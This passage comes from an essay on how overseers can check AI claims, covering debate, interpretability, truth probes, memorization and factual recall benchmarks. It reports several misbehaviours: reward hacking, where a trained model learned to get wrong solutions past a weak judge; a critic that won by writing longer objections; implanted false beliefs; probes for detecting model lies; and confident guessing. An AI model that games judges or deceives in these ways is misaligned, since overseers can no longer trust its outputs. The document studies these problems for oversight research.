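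Stronger models have since done better on such questions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a second model, the critic, agrees or disagrees with it. The judge, a weaker model, sees the whole problem and the proposed solution. Its verdicts are scored with equal weight on recognizing right and wrong solutions. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and made no measurable difference in the other two.

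The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its criticism instead of summarizing it. A good critic might name an input for which the proposed program gives the wrong output. The judge can work through that input without trusting the critic, just as it can rely on a verified quotation without trusting the debater who chose it. Five combinations are too few to establish this pattern firmly, but it fits the failures on the earlier logic task.

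Debate can also help when the judge's verdicts serve as rewards in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with rewards from a weaker Gemini judge that had no answer key. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% when the correct answers determined the reward. The critic helped more after the peak, when the model trained without one learned to get wrong solutions past the judge and became less accurate. The model trained with a critic stayed near its peak accuracy.

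This worked only because the researchers limited criticisms to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A judge can in principle check a rule-governed claim, but that doesn't help if the judge rewards something other than correctness.

### Human judges and newer models

Most of the recent experiments use AI judges, but two studies tested people on factual claims about the real world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical. GPT-4o played the experts and could cite reference sources. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy changed little with consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

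*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and gave the debaters no source to quote. The claims concerned little-known developments in science and technology. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only supported exploratory research. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy under consultancy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

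The gain looks larger than it is, because the judges in the debate condition started well below the 50% expected from guessing. There were only about 90 of these judges, too few to distinguish their final accuracy of 57.6% from guessing. A further group of about 130 people, who read debates before discussing them with others, provides better evidence. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion began, and the discussion did not raise it further.

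Arguments can therefore help people a little even without a source. Judges can check a false account of supersonic flight against what they already know about aircraft, but they have no such knowledge to use against a false account of an invented story. The accuracies are still far below the 84% and 88% that human judges reached with verified quotations, though the quotations can't explain the whole gap because the questions were also very different.

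AI judges gained less consistently from the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and these models had probably seen most of the facts in training.

### The same judge with and without a source

An experiment can test the value of a source without a debate by changing only what the judge can see. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, did this with three AI judges, the most expensive of which cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. In one example, someone asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI system replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't give the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts.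 When the judge also saw the passages, it noticed that one of them gave a price of $100–$300 per square foot.

The judges had to decide whether a source text supported each claim in a large collection. They scored 56.5–58.7% without the source and 77.5–79.5% with it, where 50% is chance. In another test, judges who saw only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% of the errors that they found with the whole text.

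A judge's ability can still matter. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable judges did better in debates about common misconceptions, which involved no hidden text.

### An experiment that would separate rules from sources

Debate seems to help most when it gives the judge something to check without having to trust the debaters. For the hidden stories, this is a verified quotation, and for a program, it can be an input that makes the program fail. It would be tempting to conclude that arbitrary facts need a source and rule-governed claims don't. The theory in the earlier sections implies this, but the debate experiments don't test it properly, because they usually change two things at once:

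| | With a source | Without a source |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary facts | Hidden stories with verified quotations | Hidden stories with arguments only |
| Rule-governed claims | Hardly tested | Mathematics, coding and logic |

The usual comparison is between invented stories (top left) and mathematics problems (bottom right). Events in a story are mostly arbitrary, while a mathematical answer follows from rules. The judge also gets quotations from the story but no source for the mathematics. If debate helps more with the stories, the reason could be access to a source or the kind of claim. It could also be that judges who can't read the story start near 50% accuracy, which leaves them more room to improve than judges who can already solve many of the mathematics problems.

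Two experiments come close to separating these explanations. Khan and colleagues varied whether debaters could quote the source text, but they tested only questions about stories. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used the same difficult science questions with no text and with an expert's explanation of the answer that the debaters could quote. The debaters also learned the right answer from that explanation, so adding it changed both what they knew and what the judge could check.

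A cleaner experiment would give the same judges both kinds of claim, each with and without a source. The claims could be about two warehouses that store numbered parcels. In the first, a short calculation repeated 50 times turns the parcel number into a shelf number. In the second, someone drew the shelf numbers at random and wrote them down. The judges know the rule for the first warehouse and that the second has none. Every claim has the same form, such as "parcel 4,581 is on shelf 62".

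For each parcel, two debaters who know the right shelf argue for different shelves. In half the trials they can quote verified lines from the warehouse's records, and in the other half they can only argue. Judges have five minutes, enough to check one or two steps of the calculation but not all 50, so debaters can help with the calculated shelves by finding the step where they disagree. Some trials should have no debaters, to show what the judges can do alone.

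The result to look at is how much more the records help with random shelves than with calculated ones:

(random, with records − random, without) − (calculated, with records − calculated, without)

Suppose judges assess 90% of the random shelves correctly with records and 50% without, and 92% of the calculated shelves correctly with records and 85% without. The records then add 40 points for random shelves and 7 for calculated ones, a difference of 33 points. If the kind of claim didn't matter, that difference would be close to zero. About 200 independent judgements in each of the four conditions would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference between the two gains.

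The condition with random shelves and no records is the hardest to run well. Judges should be right half the time in it, but they will do better if the lying debater is as unconvincing as GPT-4 was. The researchers could prevent this by using the same script for both debaters and changing only the shelf number.

Repeating the experiment with 5 and 500 steps would separate compressibility from the computation needed to check a claim. The rule would be equally short in both versions, but the judges would have much more to check with 500 steps. If their accuracy without records fell towards 50% as the number of steps grew, a short rule would be of little use to an overseer who can't carry out all the steps. According to debate theory, good debaters can largely prevent this drop in accuracy.

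## What can be checked inside a model

Debaters and checkers give an overseer more text to judge. An overseer with access to a model's weights can also look at how the model produces its answers. Researchers have worked out how one small network does modular addition by studying its weights. If they could do the same for facts, an overseer might be able to check claims that have no independent source.

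### Looking up an athlete's sport

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, tried this with 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. When the language model Pythia 2.8B reads "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it continues with "basketball". The researchers found that it does this in three stages:

1. Its first two attention layers, which pass information from word to word, bring "Michael" and "Jordan" together.
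2. Five layers of neurons turn the full name into a pattern of activity that indicates the sport.
3. Later attention layers copy the sport to the end of the sentence.

A version with only the first two stages still indicated the right sport 86% of the time. But the team couldn't explain how the five layers, which contain about 50,000 neurons, map a name to a sport.

Researchers tested two ideas about how a model recalls an athlete's sport. One was that certain neurons respond only to "Michael" and "Jordan" together and then supply everything the model knows about Michael Jordan. The same neurons should then matter for his sport and for other facts about him, but the researchers found little correlation between the two. The other idea was that the early layers turn each name into an arbitrary code, which the later layers look up. The sport should then be unreadable in the early layers, but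 it became steadily easier to read from one layer to the next.

In hindsight, the team didn't find their failure surprising. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help predict that George Brett plays baseball, so a network has to store the two facts separately. The resulting table has a long description. It could still be readable if, for example, the network had one neuron for each athlete, but that would waste capacity, and nothing in training favours a readable arrangement.

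A later post in the Google DeepMind team's series makes the argument more general. An algorithm that generalizes has intermediate steps that people can name and test. In the network that adds, one such step is the cosine of an angle, and a researcher can calculate the correct cosine and compare it with the network's value. A neuron that helps look up athletes' sports might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and other values for everyone else. If the facts are unrelated, this list is the shortest description of what the neuron does. If many athletes shared a property that predicted their sport, that property would be a rule of thumb, and the task would no longer be pure memorization.

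Real facts are rarely that arbitrary. Some surnames hint at the sport, and the network may use those hints, so part of its method could still be readable.

Failing to find intermediate steps doesn't prove that there are none, and the team tested only a few of many possible explanations. But they also failed to interpret small networks trained on random labels, even though they had all the data and could generate more. Nanda later called the results "fairly negative" and recommended other approaches to interpretability.

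The team suggests treating the lookup as a closed box and studying its output. An overseer could then see that the model has retrieved "basketball", but not whether this is correct. If the training text gave the wrong sport for an obscure player, the lookup would work the same way. By contrast, someone who reads an adding method from the weights can tell whether it is a correct way to add.

### Proving how accurate a model is

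When researchers understand the method a model uses, they can use that understanding to prove how often the model is right. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, but this quickly becomes impossible for larger models.

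The networks use a simple method of attending more to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.44 each time a number increases by 1. If the input is 12, 40, 7, 39, the 40 gets about 77% of the attention, the 39 gets 23%, and the others get almost none. A 40 next to three 39s still gets 53%.

One shorter proof uses the fact that attention averages over the numbers. Suppose the model is right when all the numbers besides the 40 and the final 39 are 12s, and also when they are all 7s. Then it is also right when they are a mixture of 12s and 7s. The proof therefore only has to cover inputs with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs use the whole explanation, including how attention grows with the size of a number, and assume the worst case wherever the explanation leaves something out.

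| Proof | Proven accuracy | Estimated arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the whole explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

The 70.2% is only a lower bound. The networks are as accurate as before, but the proof can't rule out failures on the other 29.8% of inputs. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for networks that followed the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a test of whether an explanation is both accurate and simple.

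### Why noise makes proofs long

Most of the lost accuracy comes from small irregularities in the weights that the explanation doesn't cover. Suppose a network adds up 1,000 small errors, each +1 or −1 at random. The total will typically be about 32 in either direction, because most of the errors cancel. But someone who knows only the size of each error has to allow for a total of 1,000. They would have to look at every error to prove that the errors cancel, because a random list has no shorter description.

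Something similar happened in the small transformers. They have a direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses attention and has hardly any effect. Gross and colleagues approximated this path with a simple pattern and bounded the remaining error. A careful bound let them prove an accuracy of 63.3%, but with a cruder one they could prove only 0.0003%, or fewer than 60 of the 16.8 million inputs. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer, and suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases.

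Long proofs may therefore be necessary even when the task follows a short rule. The rule for finding a maximum fits on one line, but the network that applies it also contains thousands of accidental details. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that researchers have since proved useful bounds for modular addition and related tasks. It describes writing the proofs by hand as the main bottleneck for larger models. AI models could probably do much of the writing, but that wouldn't shorten a proof that has to account for the accidental details.

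A proof of accuracy also needs a definition of the right answer. For finding the largest of four numbers, the definition is a short rule. For the telephone directory, it is the directory itself, so a proof that a model gives all 10,000 numbers correctly has to compare every answer with a trusted copy, even if we understand how the model looks them up. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives another kind of guarantee for image models, that a small part of a network agrees with the whole network across a range of inputs. This guarantee doesn't require a definition of the right answer, but the part and the whole network can agree and both be wrong.

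### Removing what a model has memorized

Even if a lookup is unreadable, it may be possible to find which weights it uses. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* by measuring curvature, or how sharply a model's error rises when its weights change slightly in a given direction.

Suppose one direction in the weights has a curvature of 1 for every passage, and another has a curvature of 100 for one passage in 10,000 and 0 for the rest. Averaged over all passages, their curvatures are 1 and 0.01. Removing the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore remove memorized passages and keep what many passages share.

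They first tried this on an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its pictures. Before the edit, the classifier gave 81.6% of those pictures their random label and 10.5% their correct label. After the edit, it gave 3.5% their random label and 66.5% their correct label. It also classified new pictures better.

They then edited three layers of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. These are the results for different kinds of task:

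| Task | Share of original performance that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the relevant text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

The edited model could still find a fact in a supplied text, but it was worse at recalling one from memory. Recall declined most for rare facts. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries hardly changed.

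Mathematics doesn't fit a simple division between rules and facts. In one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues don't know whether the model had memorized its arithmetic or needed specialized weights for precise calculation. Curvature separates widely used weights from narrowly used ones, and a short rule can depend on weights that the model rarely uses for anything else. So when a model needs low-curvature weights to produce a claim, an overseer can't infer from this that the claim is an arbitrary fact.

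*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found a cleaner separation in the Qwen2.5 models, some of whose mathematics test questions had leaked into their training data. Resetting certain layers reduced a smaller model's correct answers on 38 leaked questions from 15 to one. In the main experiments, accuracy on a test without leaked questions stayed at 70% whichever layers the researchers changed. An overseer who doesn't know what was in the training data could use the same method. If a model's accuracy falls sharply when its memorizing layers are reset, it was probably recalling the answers instead of working them out. But 38 questions is a small sample, and the study covers only one family of models.

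### Starting to recite

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for the connections that make a model start reciting memorized text. They took 4,047 Wikipedia passages that a small model, GPT-Neo-125m, could complete word for word, and shortened the beginning of each until the model no longer followed the original. They then compared the model's activity just before this point with its activity on similar passages it hadn't memorized, and found 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, that largely controlled whether it began to recite.

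Disrupting these connections also stopped recitations already under way. The model ranked the memorized next token first in 97% of passages before the disruption and in about 12% after it. Disrupting the same connections lowered that share from 77.6% to 9.3% for computer code and from 90.5% to 5.2% for ordinary web pages.

Earlier work found that memorized passages were hard to corrupt by changing selected weights. Lasy and colleagues suggest that a small circuit triggers recitation, while the text is spread throughout the model. If so, disrupting the trigger may hide a passage without erasing it. Merullo and colleagues likewise warn that memorized text may return after further training. Lasy and colleagues got poor results when they switched off the circuit's connections in more generic ways, so the circuit may partly reflect the passages they chose for comparison. They measured recitation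 and did not test whether reasoning survived.

These methods are better at describing a model as a whole than at judging a single item. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) applied a related measure, based on changes in the input, to image generators. The measure could show when a generator had begun to memorize its training images, but not how often the generator copied a particular image.

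### Does the model know this name?

It would help to know whether a model is recalling a given answer or guessing. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found directions in a model's internal activity that indicate whether it recognizes a person, film or other entity. Changing the activity along these directions made the model refuse questions about familiar entities or invent details about unfamiliar ones, which shows that the directions influence its behavior.

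A model can recognize a name without knowing a particular fact about the person. It may have read hundreds of articles about a footballer, none of which gave his birthday. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of a Polish language model, cites earlier research in which internal signals for a known answer misfired and the model made something up. The Bielik study compares famous, obscure and invented names to separate familiarity with a name from reliable knowledge.

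A model may also contain such information without expressing it. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested a model of classical Chinese on 92 real and invented historical events. The model's perplexity, which is higher for text it assigns a lower probability, was 2.39 times as high for invented events as for real ones. Yet the model used phrases of uncertainty more often on questions whose answers it had learned, because such phrases are a matter of style in classical texts. An overseer would have learned more from the model's probabilities than from its wording.

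### Truth probes and implanted facts

A truth probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity, using statements they know to be true or false, and can then apply to other statements. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested such probes on models that had learned something false.

Researchers implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, by training it on 40,000 invented documents that treated the falsehood as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One falsehood was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The trained models used most of these falsehoods when writing code or making estimates, and usually defended them when another model pointed out contradictions. Telling a model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles made little difference. In a related test, a reasoning model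 wrote that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

Standard truth probes mostly classified the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they had replaced as false. The main exceptions were blatant falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Classifying an implanted falsehood as true is arguably the right result if the aim is to find out what the model believes, but an overseer who used the probe to check facts would have approved most of the falsehoods.

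The probes gave similar readings when the researchers only stated the falsehood in the model's instructions. In that case, the model often abandoned the claim under pressure, so a standard probe may not distinguish a settled belief from a claim the model has temporarily adopted.

In a stricter follow-up test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to tell false statements from true ones. They always tested the probes on a fact left out of the training. The probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all the false events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five dated before then.

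The falsehoods that went undetected were isolated and plausible, such as that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. An inverse cube law conflicts with almost everything the model has learned about orbits, but little else depends on Indonesia's application. This fits the pattern that overseers also catch errors more easily when a claim is connected to other things they know. However, the model had also been trained on less text that directly contradicted the plausible falsehoods, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

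Even a successful probe may not have detected disbelief. It seemed to rely partly on how normal a statement was, and the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

### What the model believes and what is true

A probe that reads a model's beliefs perfectly repeats all its mistakes, including any birthday the model learned from a misprinted obituary.

The usual tests of probes can hide this limit. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines whether probes can recover a model's knowledge while it plays a character who denies the facts. It excludes every question the model gets wrong when it answers normally. This makes sense for a test of lie detection, but it leaves only questions on which the model's belief is true. A high score therefore doesn't show how the probe would behave when the model believes something false.

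A probe may not measure belief either. If a model answers truthfully in every training example, the correct answer is always the one it is about to give, so a probe could learn to detect either one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows this in a game where a model sometimes has to deceive. Probes trained only on truthful play detected the true answer in the model's middle layers but gave reversed readings in later layers. The study recommends training probes on labelled examples of deception too, if they exist. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) adds that a truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is, and that a probe trained on plain text may misread a model in conversation.

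A model's prompt can also affect what it treats as true. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained models to treat any false fact in the prompt as if they had learned it. On some tests, these models came close to ones that had learned the same falsehood from thousands of documents. The method worked more often when the researchers used more facts in training. An overseer should therefore probe a model in the setting where it will be used, with the same instructions.

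Despite these problems, reading a model's beliefs could help detect lies about things nobody else can check. If the AI assistant heard "Friday" in the supplier's unrecorded phone call and reports "Thursday", its internal activity may still indicate Friday. A probe that read this correctly 95% of the time would let the manager identify the day with the same accuracy, provided the assistant had heard correctly. The probe would not be an independent source, because it would only show what the assistant believes.

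The manager would also need a reason to trust the probe on a private conversation. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses four kinds of statement (translations, number comparisons, facts about cities and other general facts), training probes on three and testing them on the fourth. This is a sensible check, but people can look up or work out the answer in all four cases. A closer test would be to stage phone calls, record them secretly, and give the assistant a reason to lie about some of them. The recordings would show how often the probe is right. Even then, *Did you lie?* (2026) cautions that different beliefs can produce the same behaviour, and doesn't consider any single method sufficient to establish what a model believes. The probe would also miss an honest mistake that the recording would reveal, such as the assistant mishearing the supplier.

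## What models in use show

Outsiders can't see what a commercial model stored in training, but they can ask it for facts it can't work out by reasoning. Bojie Li, chief scientist of Pine AI, and a few colleagues have asked each new model about Hackergame, a yearly computer-security contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024 GPT-4o had stored the fact that the contest existed, but it produced made-up names for the puzzles. Nine months later Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real puzzles from 2023, a list anyone could check against the contest's official archive.

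In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li tested models with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Many were about when a bridge opened, when a sports club began, or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Li left out questions that a model could answer by rule, such as arithmetic on years. Among 93 models whose sizes are published, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. The logarithm of a model's size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores.

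### Estimating a model's size from its recall

The same relation gives very rough estimates of undisclosed model sizes. Doubling a model's size raises its score by less than five points, so a five-point error in the score roughly doubles or halves the estimate. Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

The first version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) found two faults. The scoring deducted points for wrong answers, but Li's code raised any negative score for a level to zero, although the paper said that it didn't. This inflated the scores of small models, which guess wrongly more often. Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, many of them because several researchers shared a name. With both faults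 corrected, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion, though they don't trust that figure either. Li replied that the paper had been premature and that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of commercial models. The current version no longer deducts points for wrong answers, and it excludes 89 questions.

A cautious model also looks smaller than it is, because "I don't know" scores zero. When tested without extended reasoning, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is estimated at about 1.3 trillion parameters and Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Li attributes the drop to more refusals.

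Newer models recall hardly more obscure facts than older models of the same size, and this result survived the criticism. Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain was 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that require reasoning, models of equal size gained about two points a month. Sturb and LawrenceC tested the result for obscure facts with several controls, and it held each time.

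One would expect this gap if skills compress and arbitrary facts don't. But developers also have much more reason to train models on science questions than on the opening dates of obscure bridges, so the difference in effort could explain part of the gap.

### Fame, date and topic

Fame helps a model with some facts more than others. For places and institutions with Wikipedia articles in at most five languages, models gave the right name 30% of the time and the right founding year 26% of the time. For those with articles in 16 or more, the figures were 73% and 47%. Li explains that thousands of texts mention a famous bridge but few of them say when it opened. On this account, the number of training texts that state the particular fact matters most. The singleton bound also depends on counts of facts, not of names. Li couldn't observe the counts and used stand-ins such as page views.

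Observations like these can't show how much compressibility matters, because it varies together with fame, date and topic. Models did much better on the founding years of journals than on those of equally prominent towns. Li's explanation is that every reference list contains a journal's name and dates. But a journal's founding year may also be partly derivable. If a journal publishes one volume a year and volume 50 appeared in 1990, then volume 1 appeared in 1941.

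Founding dates also combine more than one influence. Models knew most about institutions founded between 1900 and 1950, which have had time to accumulate records but are recent enough for many of those records to be online. The tests with share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers also compared topics that differ in more than coverage. To separate these influences, experimenters need facts that differ in only one respect, so they invent biographies.

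### Stored but not recalled

A model that gives a wrong answer may still have stored the right one. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the article up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and had it either continue the text or answer a question. To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the article. Two followed the order of the article, for example by asking where Oasis played its first show, and two reversed that order, for example by asking which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club.

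Leading models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts. When they answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that such models had missed, but at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. This suggests that reasoning mostly helped the models recall facts they had already stored.

Rare facts were harder to recall even when a model had stored them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the pages and recalled 63.3% of those it had stored. For the most-visited fifth, it had stored 99.5% and recalled 84.6% of those.

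The definitions of storage and recall make the gap between them look wider. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds once in two tries, but as recalled only if it answers all four questions correctly. A model that passed each question 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all four only 72% of the time. The 100 words of context may also help a model that has kept only part of a fact, such as the month of a birthday.

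The result also does not mean that leading models have stored nearly everything. Wikipedia covers fairly prominent subjects, and the best models answered only 22–28% of the questions correctly on the hardest level of Li's test.

People who rely on a model can learn more by asking a second question. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the questions followed the order of the source article and 74% when they reversed it. When the questions were multiple choice, most models scored higher on the reversed ones. A model's failure to recall a name, such as a band's, is therefore weak evidence about whether it would recognize that name.

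### When models decline to answer

Kalai and colleagues recommended deducting points for wrong answers, and some tests now do so. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software. Its score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so guessing raises a model's expected score only when the model is more than 50% sure. At the test's release, Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind it, reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

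Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, with 54 against Fable's 46. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Carbon gave a wrong answer to 11% of the questions it didn't get right, so it got about 59% of all questions right and under 5% wrong. Fable's users would see more correct facts than Carbon's, but also nearly five times as many false ones.

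How often a model declines to answer depends heavily on its instructions. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) removed wrong labels and repeated questions from an older OpenAI test, leaving 1,000 questions. When Epoch AI asked these questions without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. After Epoch AI began telling models in August 2026 that this was a guessing game with no penalty for errors, the average refusal rate fell from 15% to under 1%.

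The new instruction makes Epoch AI's scores a fairer measure of what models can produce, but the scores no longer measure whether models decline to answer when they are unsure. Recall has improved in any case. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that accuracy on the same test rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Newer models don't always abstain more. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones, so its net score is slightly lower. When testing Opus 5, Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases where the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. An overseer who takes a confident tone as a sign of knowledge will accept some of these guesses.

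### Looking claims up

Instead of trusting a model's memory, an automated fact-checker can split a text into separate claims, search the web for each one and have a language model decide whether the results support it. In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei, Yang and colleagues tested such a system on about 16,000 claims, and it agreed with human raters on 72%. When the researchers examined 100 disagreements themselves, they sided with the system in 76. Checking an answer of about 32 claims cost $0.19, or 0.6 cents per claim, compared with about 12 cents for human raters.

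Models can also search before they answer. On FActScore, which checks each claim in biographies written by a model, gpt-5-thinking had a hallucination rate of 3.7% without browsing (OpenAI, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*) and 1.0% with it (OpenAI, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*). Search doesn't help as much everywhere. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites 2025 research in which legal tools that retrieve documents before answering still made things up 17–33% of the time.

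A search can also find a source that is wrong. Li checked obscure entries in Wikidata, the public database behind many of the questions, against other websites. Founding years agreed about 95% of the time, but company headquarters locations agreed only 25% of the time. The locations often differed because the company had moved. Li corrected five answers in the test, and all five questions were easier than they had seemed, because models had been giving the right answer. An overseer who rewarded agreement with the database would have penalized those correct answers.

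Several sources are better than one only if they are independent. Suppose one birth record in 20 is wrong. If three websites each took a person's birthday from a different record, they would hardly ever give the same wrong date. If all three copied the same record, the chance that they are all wrong would still be 1 in 20. A fact-checker that counts matching pages can't distinguish the two cases unless it traces where each page got the date.

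Text written by models makes this worse. An assistant may guess the year a museum opened, and someone may publish the answer. A fact-checker then finds the page and takes it as confirmation, although the year came from the same assistant. The fewer other pages mention the museum, the more weight this one carries. The page may also end up in the training data of later models.

Something similar already seems to happen when developers train models on other models' answers. When two models from different companies both got an obscure question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer only 2% of the time on average. But Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 gave the same wrong answer as each of four models from other developers 36–50% of the time, and Li suspects that Baidu trained it on text from several of them.

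When models are independent, their agreement is evidence that an answer is right. Suppose two models each answer 30% of obscure questions correctly and always guess when they don't know. If their successes are independent, and they give the same wrong answer in 2% of the cases where both are wrong, then both are right 9% of the time and both give the same wrong answer 1% of the time. An answer they agree on is therefore right about 90% of the time. If they give the same wrong answer in half of those cases, as versions of one model can, that figure falls below 50%. The result for independent models is more encouraging than the results with yes-or-no questions, because two models can give different wrong answers to an open question.

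### Invented citations

A court citation is an arbitrary fact, since no rule determines which case appears on page 892 of a particular volume. Yet an invented citation is among the easiest falsehoods to expose, because courts publish their decisions and others index them. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service from the Free Law Project that compares the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its collection and flags any it can't find.

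The more complete an index is, the more likely it is that a citation flagged as missing from it is invented. Suppose 50 of 1,000 citations are invented. Checking them against an index that contains 99% of the real ones flags about 60 citations, of which 84% are invented. If the index contains only 90%, the check flags about 145, of which about a third are invented.

Lawyers and people representing themselves still submit invented cases, which an index of real cases can expose only if someone checks it. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database maintained by the researcher Damien Charlotin, lists more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide involving material fabricated by AI. Over 800 of these concern licensed lawyers. The database covers only decisions that discuss the use of AI, so it doesn't count false citations that nobody noticed.

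Other legal errors take more work to find. A real case may not support the point it is cited for, and a reviewer has to read the case to notice. A later court may have overturned it, and checking that requires a citator, a service that tracks how courts have treated earlier decisions. Hicks adds that even the strongest models sometimes concede points the client didn't need to give up, which a reviewer can catch only by knowing the client and the dispute. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa (2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief.

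An index also can't show who invented a case. In December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found that two cases in a lawyer's brief didn't exist. The lawyer admitted this but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief, and couldn't explain where the cases came from. The court struck them out and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel without deciding their origin. *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (Newsroom America, 2026) points out that a public tracker of AI failures nevertheless listed generative AI as the system involved. The tracker had no evidence that settled whether AI was used, and the lawyer's denial doesn't settle it either.

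### Proofs and where they came from

The same split between a claim and its origin appeared in mathematics in 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning that the speed they predict can become infinite under a smooth outside force. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison, a large team of AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and translating it into Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours.

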